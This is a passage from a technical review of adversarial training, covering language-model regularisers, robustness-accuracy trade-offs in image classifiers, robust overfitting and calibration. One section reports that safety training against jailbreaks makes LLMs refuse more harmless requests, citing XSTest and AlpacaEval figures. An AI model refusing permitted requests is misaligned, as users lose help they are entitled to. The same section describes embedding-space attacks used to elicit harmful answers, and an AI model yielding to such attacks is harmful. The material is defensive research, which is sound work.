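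On WikiText-2, adversarial training helped less when the baseline model was better. When Wang and colleagues replaced the softmax with a more expressive mixture of several softmaxes, the ordinary model improved and the gain from adversarial training fell from 0.067 to 0.030 nats. Adding a method that partly shuffles the training text reduced the gain to 0.017. The trend is less clear on Penn Treebank, where the corresponding gains were 0.041, 0.029 and 0.032. The effect of sample size is harder to judge, because WikiText-103 has over a hundred times as many words as Penn Treebank and showed a similar gain, but the network was also different.

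### What the adversarial softmax leaves open

In Wang and colleagues' method, the adversary changes the model's parameters, not its input. They intended it as a regulariser and didn't test whether the trained models resisted attacks on the text. Their results show that a worst-case objective can improve clean likelihood, but not that training a model to resist evasion attacks can.

The adversary may not account for all of the improvement either. Wang and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the input embeddings, with a variance that fell from 0.2 to zero during training. They say the noise speeds up convergence, but such noise is also a regulariser, and their tables include no model trained with the noise but without the adversary. The baseline scores also come from earlier publications, so other differences in training could have contributed.

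*Generative Adversarial Training Can Improve Neural Language Models* (Movahedi and Shakery, 2022) uses a method closer to an ordinary evasion attack, perturbing the input embeddings, the vectors through which the network reads each word. A second, smaller recurrent network learned to produce perturbations that maximize the language model's loss, which added about 20% to the training time. Compared with the same published AWD-LSTM scores, test perplexity fell from 57.30 to 55.46 on Penn Treebank (0.033 nats per word) and from 65.80 to 62.65 on WikiText-2 (0.049 nats per word). These gains are smaller than those from the adversarial softmax, but they show that perturbing the inputs can also help.

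These are all small recurrent models, while nearly all large language models are now transformers. Wang and colleagues also tried their method on transformers for translation. On English to German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.30 to 28.43 for the smaller of two models. BLEU is computed from finished translations, so the increase doesn't show whether the likelihood also improved.

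### Adversarial fine-tuning

From 2019, researchers applied adversarial training to BERT and RoBERTa, transformers that learn by filling in missing words. Developers then fine-tune these models, training them further on a smaller labelled dataset for a particular task. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial fine-tuning improves results on clean data, leaving security aside. They perturbed input embeddings because changing words can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label.

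FreeLB builds each perturbation in several steps, as PGD does. Standard PGD training updates the model using only the final perturbation, but FreeLB averages the parameter gradients from all the steps, so the model learns from mild perturbations as well as severe ones. The extra gradients require almost no additional computation, because each step already requires a pass through the network.

On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the overall test score of a small BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4. A large RoBERTa model started much higher and gained less, going from 88.5 to 88.8. Some of the biggest improvements were on small datasets. RoBERTa's median validation score over five runs rose from 67.6 to 71.1 on CoLA, which has 8,500 training sentences, but only from 90.2 to 90.6 on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the results, because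 BERT's test scores got slightly worse on MRPC, which has only 3,700 examples.

*SMART* (2019) presents adversarial regularisation as a remedy for overfitting during fine-tuning, and reports improvements on GLUE and several other benchmarks. It combines an adversarial penalty, which discourages the model's output from changing much when the input changes slightly, with an optimisation method that prevents overly large updates, so the overall gains can't be attributed to the adversarial penalty alone.

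Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, extended the idea to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text. Their method, ALUM, minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),f(x))$$

The first term is the clean loss. The second compares the model's prediction for the perturbed embeddings with its prediction for the clean ones, rather than with the true answer. This suits predicting missing words because several words may fit the same gap. In pre-training, Liu and colleagues gave the second term a weight of α = 10 but used a tiny radius, ε = 0.00001, and a single attack step.

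They also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps instead of 1 million, to match the training time of ALUM, whose adversarial steps take longer. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading comprehension test, ordinary BERT scored 88.5, the longer-trained BERT 89.6 and ALUM 90.8, so nearly half of ALUM's apparent gain of 2.3 points came from longer training. On MNLI, further adversarial pre-training raised the large RoBERTa model's accuracy from 90.2% to 90.9%, while further ordinary pre-training raised it only to 90.3%.

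Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both contrast their results with those for image classifiers, whose clean accuracy adversarial training often lowers. Liu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled text may help and that embedding perturbations may stay closer to realistic inputs than pixel perturbations do, but they tested neither explanation. Both papers report gains in task scores such as accuracy, not in likelihood.

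### Random noise can have a similar effect

In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) replaced the adversary with random noise. They set the size of the noise by FreeLB's rule but sampled it uniformly, with no gradient steps. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses.

When evaluated without noise, the noise-trained model had a much higher loss on its Alpaca training data than an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, a different instruction dataset. It also reproduced fewer of the exact phrases in the training responses. The adversarial softmax's training curves show a similar pattern, so this kind of regularisation doesn't require a worst-case attack. But because Evol-Instruct isn't a held-out part of Alpaca, the lower loss may show that the model adapted less to Alpaca's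 style, not that it would predict new Alpaca responses better.

Training with noise lowered the model's loss on other text only slightly, but it seemed to improve the quality of its answers far more. On AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares two answers to the same instruction, the win rate against an older model rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The noise-trained models also wrote longer answers, which such judges tend to prefer, although Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the improvement. Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks hardly changed.

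### Training large models to refuse harmful requests

More recent work returns to security. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model give harmful answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Searching for such prompts word by word is slow, so *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests instead. This is continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each update has two parts:

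1. For a harmful request, an attack finds the small change to the embeddings that makes a harmful answer most likely. The model then learns to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely.
2. For ordinary requests, the model learns from normal answers without any perturbation, so that it stays useful.

CAT differs from the earlier methods in what it teaches the model with perturbed examples. FreeLB keeps the correct label, so it can smooth the model's predictions for the task. CAT teaches the model to refuse, and refusals seldom follow ordinary requests in clean data. There is therefore little reason to expect CAT to reduce estimation error on ordinary text, and if the model starts refusing harmless requests too, it will fit clean data worse.

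Three papers from 2026 measure the side-effects on open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, used XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound harmful, and recorded how often the model complied. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, used 40 simple harmless requests. Both also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, used AlpacaEval win rates with a correction for answer length. The table shows a selection of their results for CAT:

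| Source | Model | Clean measure | Before (%) | After CAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | XSTest compliance | 66.0 | 46.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | XSTest compliance | 74.8 | 54.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Simple harmless requests | 100 | 100 |
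| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Simple harmless requests | 100 | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | MMLU | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Fu and Wang | Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Fu and Wang | Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 91.0 | 15.8 |

The apparent harm depends heavily on the measure. CAT appears to do almost no harm on MMLU or, in most cases, on simple harmless requests. XSTest shows many more refusals, and the win rate fell for all six models that Fu and Wang tested. The three groups also trained their models with different settings, so the choice of measure may not explain all of the variation.

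Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B to refuse a wide range of newly generated harmful prompts, with no perturbations to the embeddings. XSTest compliance fell from 66.0% to 53.6%, while MMLU rose slightly to 64.4%. When they added adversarial perturbations, compliance fell further to 46.4% and MMLU was 63.9%. Training on refusals therefore caused most of the drop in compliance, and the perturbations caused about a third.

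How much adversarial training harms a model's ordinary behavior depends on the training setup. When Hu and colleagues varied the attack and the weight on staying close to the original model, they kept compliance near its original level and got about as much robustness as earlier methods. Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, and Vicuna-7B's win rate rose from 36.7% under plain CAT to 65.1%. But they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain some of the recovery. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

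Zhang and colleagues used distributionally robust optimisation to give more weight to the harmful prompts with the highest loss. When they applied one version of this to a variant of CAT that trains without ordinary requests, the share of simple harmless requests that Zephyr-7B answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The same change raised Llama-2-7B's share from 85% to 97.5%.

### Perplexity is the missing measurement

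None of the three papers reports perplexity on ordinary text among its main results, and the measures they do report can't substitute for it. MMLU, for example, measures accuracy, which can stay the same while the model's probabilities change.

A model can also become nearly useless for some harmless requests while its perplexity barely changes. Suppose a model used to answer a harmless request every time and now refuses it nine times in ten, but gives the same answers as before when it complies. The log-probability of each answer falls by log 10, or 2.3 nats. For a 200-word answer, this is only 0.012 nats per word, which raises perplexity by about 1% and is less than a third of the gain from the adversarial softmax on Penn Treebank.

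*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) tracks the loss on held-out text, but for a three-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. Its defence trains the model to reconstruct its input words from the gradients of its loss, without using adversarial examples. These results are therefore a poor guide to how CAT affects a large model's perplexity.

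## When does adversarial training raise or lower a classifier's clean accuracy?

At the radii that defenders use, adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's clean accuracy, by about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10. Gains occur mostly with small training sets, small radii and large networks that would otherwise overfit. These results concern accuracy, which can improve or worsen without the log loss doing the same.

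### Gains from small samples and small radii

The early gains on MNIST came from networks that tended to overfit. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on different amounts of data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data, and with enough data the adversarially trained classifiers did worse than ordinary ones.

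With the full training sets, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the radius ε, the most the attacker may change each pixel. The table gives clean test accuracy by radius. Ordinary training reached 99.31% on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Radius | Mixed training (%) | Adversarial examples only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.43 | 99.36 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.22 | 98.99 |
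| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.17 | 97.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 |

The two gains on MNIST amount to 12 and 5 images out of 10,000, so they could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest radius lowers clean accuracy by more than two points. Adding clean images back into training recovers some of that accuracy but lowers accuracy on attacked images. At a radius of 8/255, clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with purely adversarial training, and accuracy on attacked images was 4.4 points lower.

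### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) report the clearest gains in clean accuracy on a large dataset in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They suspected that training on both clean and adversarial images did badly on ImageNet because of batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have features with different distributions, so when a batch contains both, the shared mean and variance describe neither kind well.

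Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind its own normalisation layers and shares all the other weights:

1. Attack a batch of clean images, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers and on the adversarial images with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the network.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

The next table compares the methods at a radius of 4/255. EfficientNet-B0 and B7 are the smallest and largest networks in their family, and ResNet is an older design.

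| Network | Ordinary training (%) | Mixed training (%) | AdvProp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

With separate normalisation, adversarial training raised the ResNets' clean accuracy instead of lowering it. Separate normalisation mattered much less for EfficientNet-B7, which already gained 0.6 points from plain mixed training. Xie and colleagues attribute that gain to a stronger network and a smaller radius than the 16/255 used in earlier work. When they raised the radius to 6/255, AdvProp improved slightly to 85.3%, while plain mixed training fell to 85.0%.

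The best radius also depends on the network. Adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 did worse than the normally trained version at 4/255, but reached 77.6% at 1/255. EfficientNet-B7 did best at the larger radii. A small network overfits less, so we expect it to tolerate only weak regularisation.

Another sign that AdvProp acts as a regulariser is that it helps less when something else already limits overfitting. It raised B7's accuracy by 0.9 points with basic image processing, but by 0.7 points with AutoAugment, which trains the network on rotated, sheared and otherwise distorted images.

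Xie and colleagues used AdvProp only to improve recognition of unattacked images, not as a defence. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers meant for clean images. If clean images pass through B7's auxiliary normalisation layers instead, accuracy drops from 85.2% to 83.3%, although every other weight is the same. The shared weights therefore support two somewhat different classifiers, much as the flow model with mixed training seemed to hold two densities.

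The extra accuracy also takes much more compute. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that when AdvProp was stopped after 15 epochs to match the compute of ordinary training, its accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8%. An ordinary network trained with seven times the compute would be a fairer baseline.

### The cost of a defence

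Clean accuracy is lower for a network that has to withstand attacks. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give standard figures for a large wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Ordinary training reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 0.8% under attack, while PGD adversarial training reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack.

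On ImageNet, reported losses in clean accuracy range from under one point, in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, to about 15. Much of this range comes from differences in the attack, the network and the share of clean images. Xie and colleagues' EfficientNet-B3 reached 78.2% accuracy when trained only on adversarial images at 4/255, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. When they switched to clean images for the last part of training, the deficit shrank to 0.2 points, and the larger B7 finished 0.3 points above its baseline. Because that schedule ends without adversarial images, these results are weak evidence of how much clean accuracy a working defence would lose.

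A defender can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into natural error, on images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, on images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. Their method, TRADES, uses this split to trade one kind of error against the other. In the comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES had 16.0% natural error and 28.6% boundary error, while PGD training had 12.7% and 41.5%. Clean accuracy was thus 3.3 points lower with TRADES, and accuracy under attack was 9.6 points higher.

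Plain adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about as much in recent experiments. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of wide ResNet at the same radius and got 86.5% clean accuracy. A smaller ResNet-18 got 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The baseline in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached 87.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 51.8% under attack.

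### Predictive but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of this loss is unavoidable because ordinary classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. They demonstrate this with a simple data model in which the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

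With 1,600 weak features and η = 0.1, each feature alone predicts the label correctly only 54% of the time. But their average has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/40, or 0.025. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds four standard deviations, so a classifier that uses this average is 99.997% accurate.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y. The same classifier is now wrong 99.997% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a standard linear classifier at this radius puts no weight on the weak features. Clean accuracy falls by five points, and adding training data cannot restore it.

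A better algorithm couldn't avoid the trade-off here either. Any classifier with a clean error rate of e has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack.

The conflict largely disappears with a smaller radius. At a radius of 0.05, the attacked average still has a mean of 0.05y, two standard deviations from zero. Its accuracy under attack is 97.7%, higher than that of the strong feature, so using it still helps a robust classifier.

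The researchers looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. Ordinary classifiers trained on only the most strongly correlated pixels were robust, and adding weaker pixels raised their clean accuracy but lowered their robustness.

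This threshold also gives a simple explanation of why adversarial training helps with few examples and hurts with many. A useless feature with standard deviation 1 has a chance correlation of about 1/√n with the label in a sample of n examples. With 100 examples that is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 removes most useless features. With 10,000 examples, chance correlations are about 0.01, so nearly everything the same threshold removes is real information.

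It is less certain whether image datasets contain many features of this kind. Raghunathan and colleagues object that people easily recognise the attacked images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that machines beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features.

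### Correct extra examples can mislead

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning problem in which the best predictor is perfectly accurate and robust, but adversarial training on a finite sample still lowers clean accuracy. The problem is convex, so poor optimisation can't be the cause.

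The later paper reduces the idea to a linear regression with three inputs and no noise. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many weight vectors fit this example. The one with the smallest Euclidean length is (0, 0, 1), which matches the true second and third weights but not the first.

We now add a second example, (1, 1, 0), also with the correct label 1, to represent the extra points that adversarial training supplies. The first two weights must then sum to 1, and the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved halfway to its true value, but the second has moved away from its true value.

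The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error is the sum, over all inputs, of the squared weight error times the input's variance. If the first two inputs both have a variance of 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the second input instead has a variance of 10, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. The extra example is correct in both cases, but it raises the error in the second because the rule for choosing among perfect fits ignores the inputs' variances.

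In this example, the defence increases estimation error instead of reducing it. The harm disappears once the data cover every direction, because only the true weights then fit the data. If this explanation is right, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10.

That seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training did worse relative to ordinary training as they added data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) suggests how both results could hold. It proves, for two simple data models, that extra data can first widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers, and it identifies when further data begins to close the gap. The conflicting results may come from different parts of this curve, although the two experiments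 also used different attacks and networks.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found that, in theoretical models, more data lowers an adversarially trained classifier's clean error when the attacker is weak, meaning the perturbation radius is small. Against a medium attacker, more data raises the error over an intermediate range of sample sizes. Against a strong attacker, more data raises it almost from the start. More data brings the classifier closer to the robust optimum, which may classify clean data badly when the radius is large.

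Researchers can use unlabelled images to test how much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second classifier then trains adversarially on these and the original images. With 500,000 extra images, Raghunathan and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training also improved with the same images, reaching 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6. A shortage of data therefore accounts for a good part of the loss, and the remaining gap could come from fragile features or from a sample that is still too small.

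The effect on clean accuracy also depends on how the training images are changed. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a classifier on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with self-training. Photographs vary in angle and position, so learning to ignore this variation probably helps with new photographs too.

### Robust learning needs more examples

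*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples are needed to classify clean and attacked inputs. Its main model has two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means, θ and −θ. A simple way to learn a classifier is to multiply each training input by its label, average the results and use the average as the weights.

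Suppose each example has 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Weights learned from a single example have errors that are typically five times as large as the true values. Yet they classify more than 99.9% of new clean examples correctly, because the errors largely cancel across the 10,000 features. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.5 can make the effects of these errors add up instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls almost to zero. Averaging ten examples shrinks the errors enough to bring accuracy under attack above 99%.

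Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with d-dimensional inputs and a suitable noise level, one training example is enough for high clean accuracy, while high robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the perturbation radius. Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the number of examples. They also show that no algorithm can do much better.

This result explains low accuracy under attack better than it explains a loss of clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the average that resists attack also classifies clean inputs well. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet that fitted its adversarial training examples completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It still classified about 87% of clean test images correctly, so most of its failure to generalise was on attacked images.

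### Large radii and small networks

If an attacker can change an image of a cat so that it really looks like a dog, training the classifier to label it "cat" will teach it something false. Tsipras and colleagues say that such changes become possible on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.125 of the pixel range, about four times the usual 8/255. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, complain that conventional radii now allow changes well above the threshold of human perception. However, a visible change doesn't necessarily alter the correct label.

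The measured losses also occur well below the radius where labels would change. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points at a radius of 2/255. On MNIST, it fell by 1.9 points at a radius of 0.3, even though most pixels are so close to black or white that rounding them would undo nearly all of the attack and leave the digit intact. Changed labels therefore can't explain these losses, though they may explain what happens under much stronger attacks.

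Adversarial training could also lower clean accuracy because the network is too small to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. This explanation doesn't fit CIFAR-10 well, since the network Schmidt and colleagues trained had enough capacity to fit every adversarial training example. It fits ImageNet better, where the accuracy loss from mixed training shrank from 3.2 points for ResNet-50 to 1.4 for ResNet-200, and became a gain for the largest EfficientNets. Size can't be the only factor, because ResNet-200 is large and still lost accuracy.

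Adversarial training may also leave part of a network unused. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified vision transformer, a network that uses attention to decide which patches of an image to combine. At small perturbation radii, training proceeds much as it does on clean data. At moderate radii, the attention weights barely change from their starting values, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. A linear model is good enough for the paper's artificial data, so the upper bound on clean error is the same at small and moderate radii. It is unlikely to be good enough for real photographs.

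### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training acts as a regulariser on clean data, yet adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack peaked at 52.9% partway through 200 epochs of training and fell to 45.2% by the end. This decline typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, when the network starts to fit its training examples more closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to the pattern, known as robust overfitting, in 2020. According to Liu and colleagues, Rice's team found that standard remedies such as explicit regularisation and data augmentation did no better than stopping early.

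Adversarial training can reduce overfitting on the clean loss while overfitting the adversarial loss. It adds a penalty to the clean loss that keeps the network from fitting its clean examples too closely, but it minimizes the adversarial loss on the training set directly, as ordinary training does with the clean loss. Work by Schmidt and colleagues suggests that the adversarial loss takes far more data to learn, so 50,000 images can be enough for the clean loss but too few for the adversarial loss.

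Liu and colleagues tried to curb robust overfitting by combining adversarial training with distributionally robust optimisation. Their adversary acts in two stages:

1. It moves the training images to increase the loss, within a Wasserstein distance ε.
2. It then gives more weight to the images with the highest loss, within a Kullback-Leibler budget γ.

The second stage allows for sampling error, since a finite training set may contain too few of the difficult cases the network will later have to classify. With the default γ of 0.1, the adversary could nearly triple the weight of the hardest tenth of the images. The budget also keeps every image's weight above zero.

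On CIFAR-10, the extra adversary reduced the drop from the best to the final accuracy under attack from 7.75 points to 3.36. It raised final accuracy under attack from 45.2% to 48.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 83.3%. Doubling γ to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%. The method's best accuracy under this attack was 52.0%, compared with 52.9% for plain adversarial training. If a defender can stop training at the right moment, the extra adversary therefore brings no clear benefit on this measure and lowers clean accuracy.

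### Hard examples and images near the boundary

Lee and colleagues traced robust overfitting to particular training images. They ranked the images in CIFAR-10 by how often a network misclassified them during training, then tracked the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000. After the learning rate dropped, the adversarially trained network began to classify the hard images correctly under attack, and its accuracy on attacked test images began to fall rapidly at the same time. Accuracy on the easy images did not change, so they are unlikely to be the cause. The pattern grew stronger as the radius increased, and was much weaker in ordinary training.

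The researchers think the network can fit hard images under attack only by memorising their labels. An attack makes an image near the decision boundary much harder to classify but hardly affects one that the network classifies confidently, as with the margins in logistic regression. When the researchers removed hard images from training, accuracy on attacked test images rose. Because it is difficult to find the right cutoff for removing images, they propose keeping every image but softening its label in proportion to its difficulty, so that the network is trained to be less confident on harder images.

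This is nearly the opposite of Liu and colleagues' method, in which the adversary gives hard images more weight. Both groups report less overfitting or better robustness, so the weight on hard images can't fully explain these results. Both methods may make it harder to reach a very low training loss by memorising, Liu and colleagues' by penalising mistakes on hard images more heavily and this one by no longer rewarding full confidence on them.

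*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that defenders can avoid some of the loss in clean accuracy. It examines CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with only a tenth of the usual radius. Training with smaller changes to these images, or none, had almost no effect on the network's final robustness, and a suitably small change improved clean accuracy. Reducing the changes to all the other images, however, made the network much less robust.

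Wang and colleagues suggest that training on full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary makes the boundary more complicated but does little to help the network handle new images. Their method therefore limits attacks on these images to a smaller, fixed radius. It also encourages the network's predictions to change smoothly between two altered versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, they report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods. At least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy therefore seems unnecessary for robustness.

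### Training against probable changes

A defender who mainly fears random disturbances can settle for less than worst-case protection. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) aim to raise the probability that a classifier stays correct after a random Gaussian change to its input. They draw several harmful changes for each image and weight each one by exp(−c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, three changes with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 get 59%, 36% and 5% of the weight, whereas standard adversarial training would use only the third.

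In their experiments, this weighting consistently improved the probability of staying correct, and it also helped PGD training by that measure. In theory, the method is training with random noise rather than worst-case training, because the quantity it maximises equals a constant minus c times the average loss under Gaussian noise. However, a small number of harmful draws will still tilt the estimate towards the attacker.

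In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, aiming to withstand random noise leads to a very different classifier than aiming to withstand an attacker. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each of the 1,600 weak features typically moves their average by only 0.005, which is small compared with the average's mean of 0.1. A classifier can therefore use the weak features to reach clean accuracy above 99.9% and still withstand the noise. The same classifier would be wrong almost every time against an attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.2 in the worst direction.

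## How does adversarial training change a classifier's probabilities on clean inputs?

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less confident. Ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident, so lower confidence can improve the log loss on clean inputs even while clean accuracy falls. But lowering an ordinary network's confidence after training, by adjusting a single number, can improve the log loss just as much.

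### Calibration and refinement

Log loss can improve while accuracy falls because log loss depends so heavily on confident mistakes. If a two-class model is 99% confident, a right answer adds 0.01 nats to the loss and a wrong answer adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can add more to the total than hundreds of right answers.

Log loss splits into two parts. Take all the inputs that get the same prediction p, and let π be the actual frequencies of the labels among them. Then

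$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and H is the entropy. The first term measures calibration, and is zero when the classifier's stated confidence matches its rate of success. The second measures refinement, or how well the predictions separate the cases. It is small when the inputs that get the same prediction nearly all have the same label.

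Two calibrated models with equal accuracy can differ in refinement. If a two-class model assigns 90% probability to its predicted class on every input and is right 90% of the time, its log loss is 0.33. Another model might assign 99% on half of the inputs and 81% on the rest, and be right at those rates. It is also 90% accurate, but its log loss is 0.27.

The next table compares an overconfident ordinary model with a calibrated robust one that is slightly less accurate:

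| Two-class model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 99% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Robust | 88% | 88% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary, rescaled | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The robust model's log loss is 0.10 nats lower than the ordinary model's, although it makes more mistakes. The whole gain comes from calibration, since the robust model's refinement is worse. The ordinary model has the lower log loss once its confidence falls to 90%.

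Many studies report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of log loss. To compute it, researchers sort the test examples into buckets by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across buckets, weighting each bucket by its size. The ECE is 9 percentage points for the ordinary model and zero for the other two, even though those two have different log losses, 0.37 and 0.33.

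### Temperature scaling

The standard way to rescale confidence is temperature scaling. It divides a classifier's logits, the raw scores z that go into the softmax function, by the same number T:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A T above 1 lowers confidence. For the ordinary model in the table, T = 2.09 lowers it from 99% to 90%. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Inputs that had different predictions still do, so the refinement term doesn't change either.

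Developers choose T on held-out data after training, and fitting only one number carries little risk of overfitting. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibration fitted on one set of examples carried over well to a separate test set, including for language models, though it isn't a study of adversarial training.

### Why robust networks are less confident

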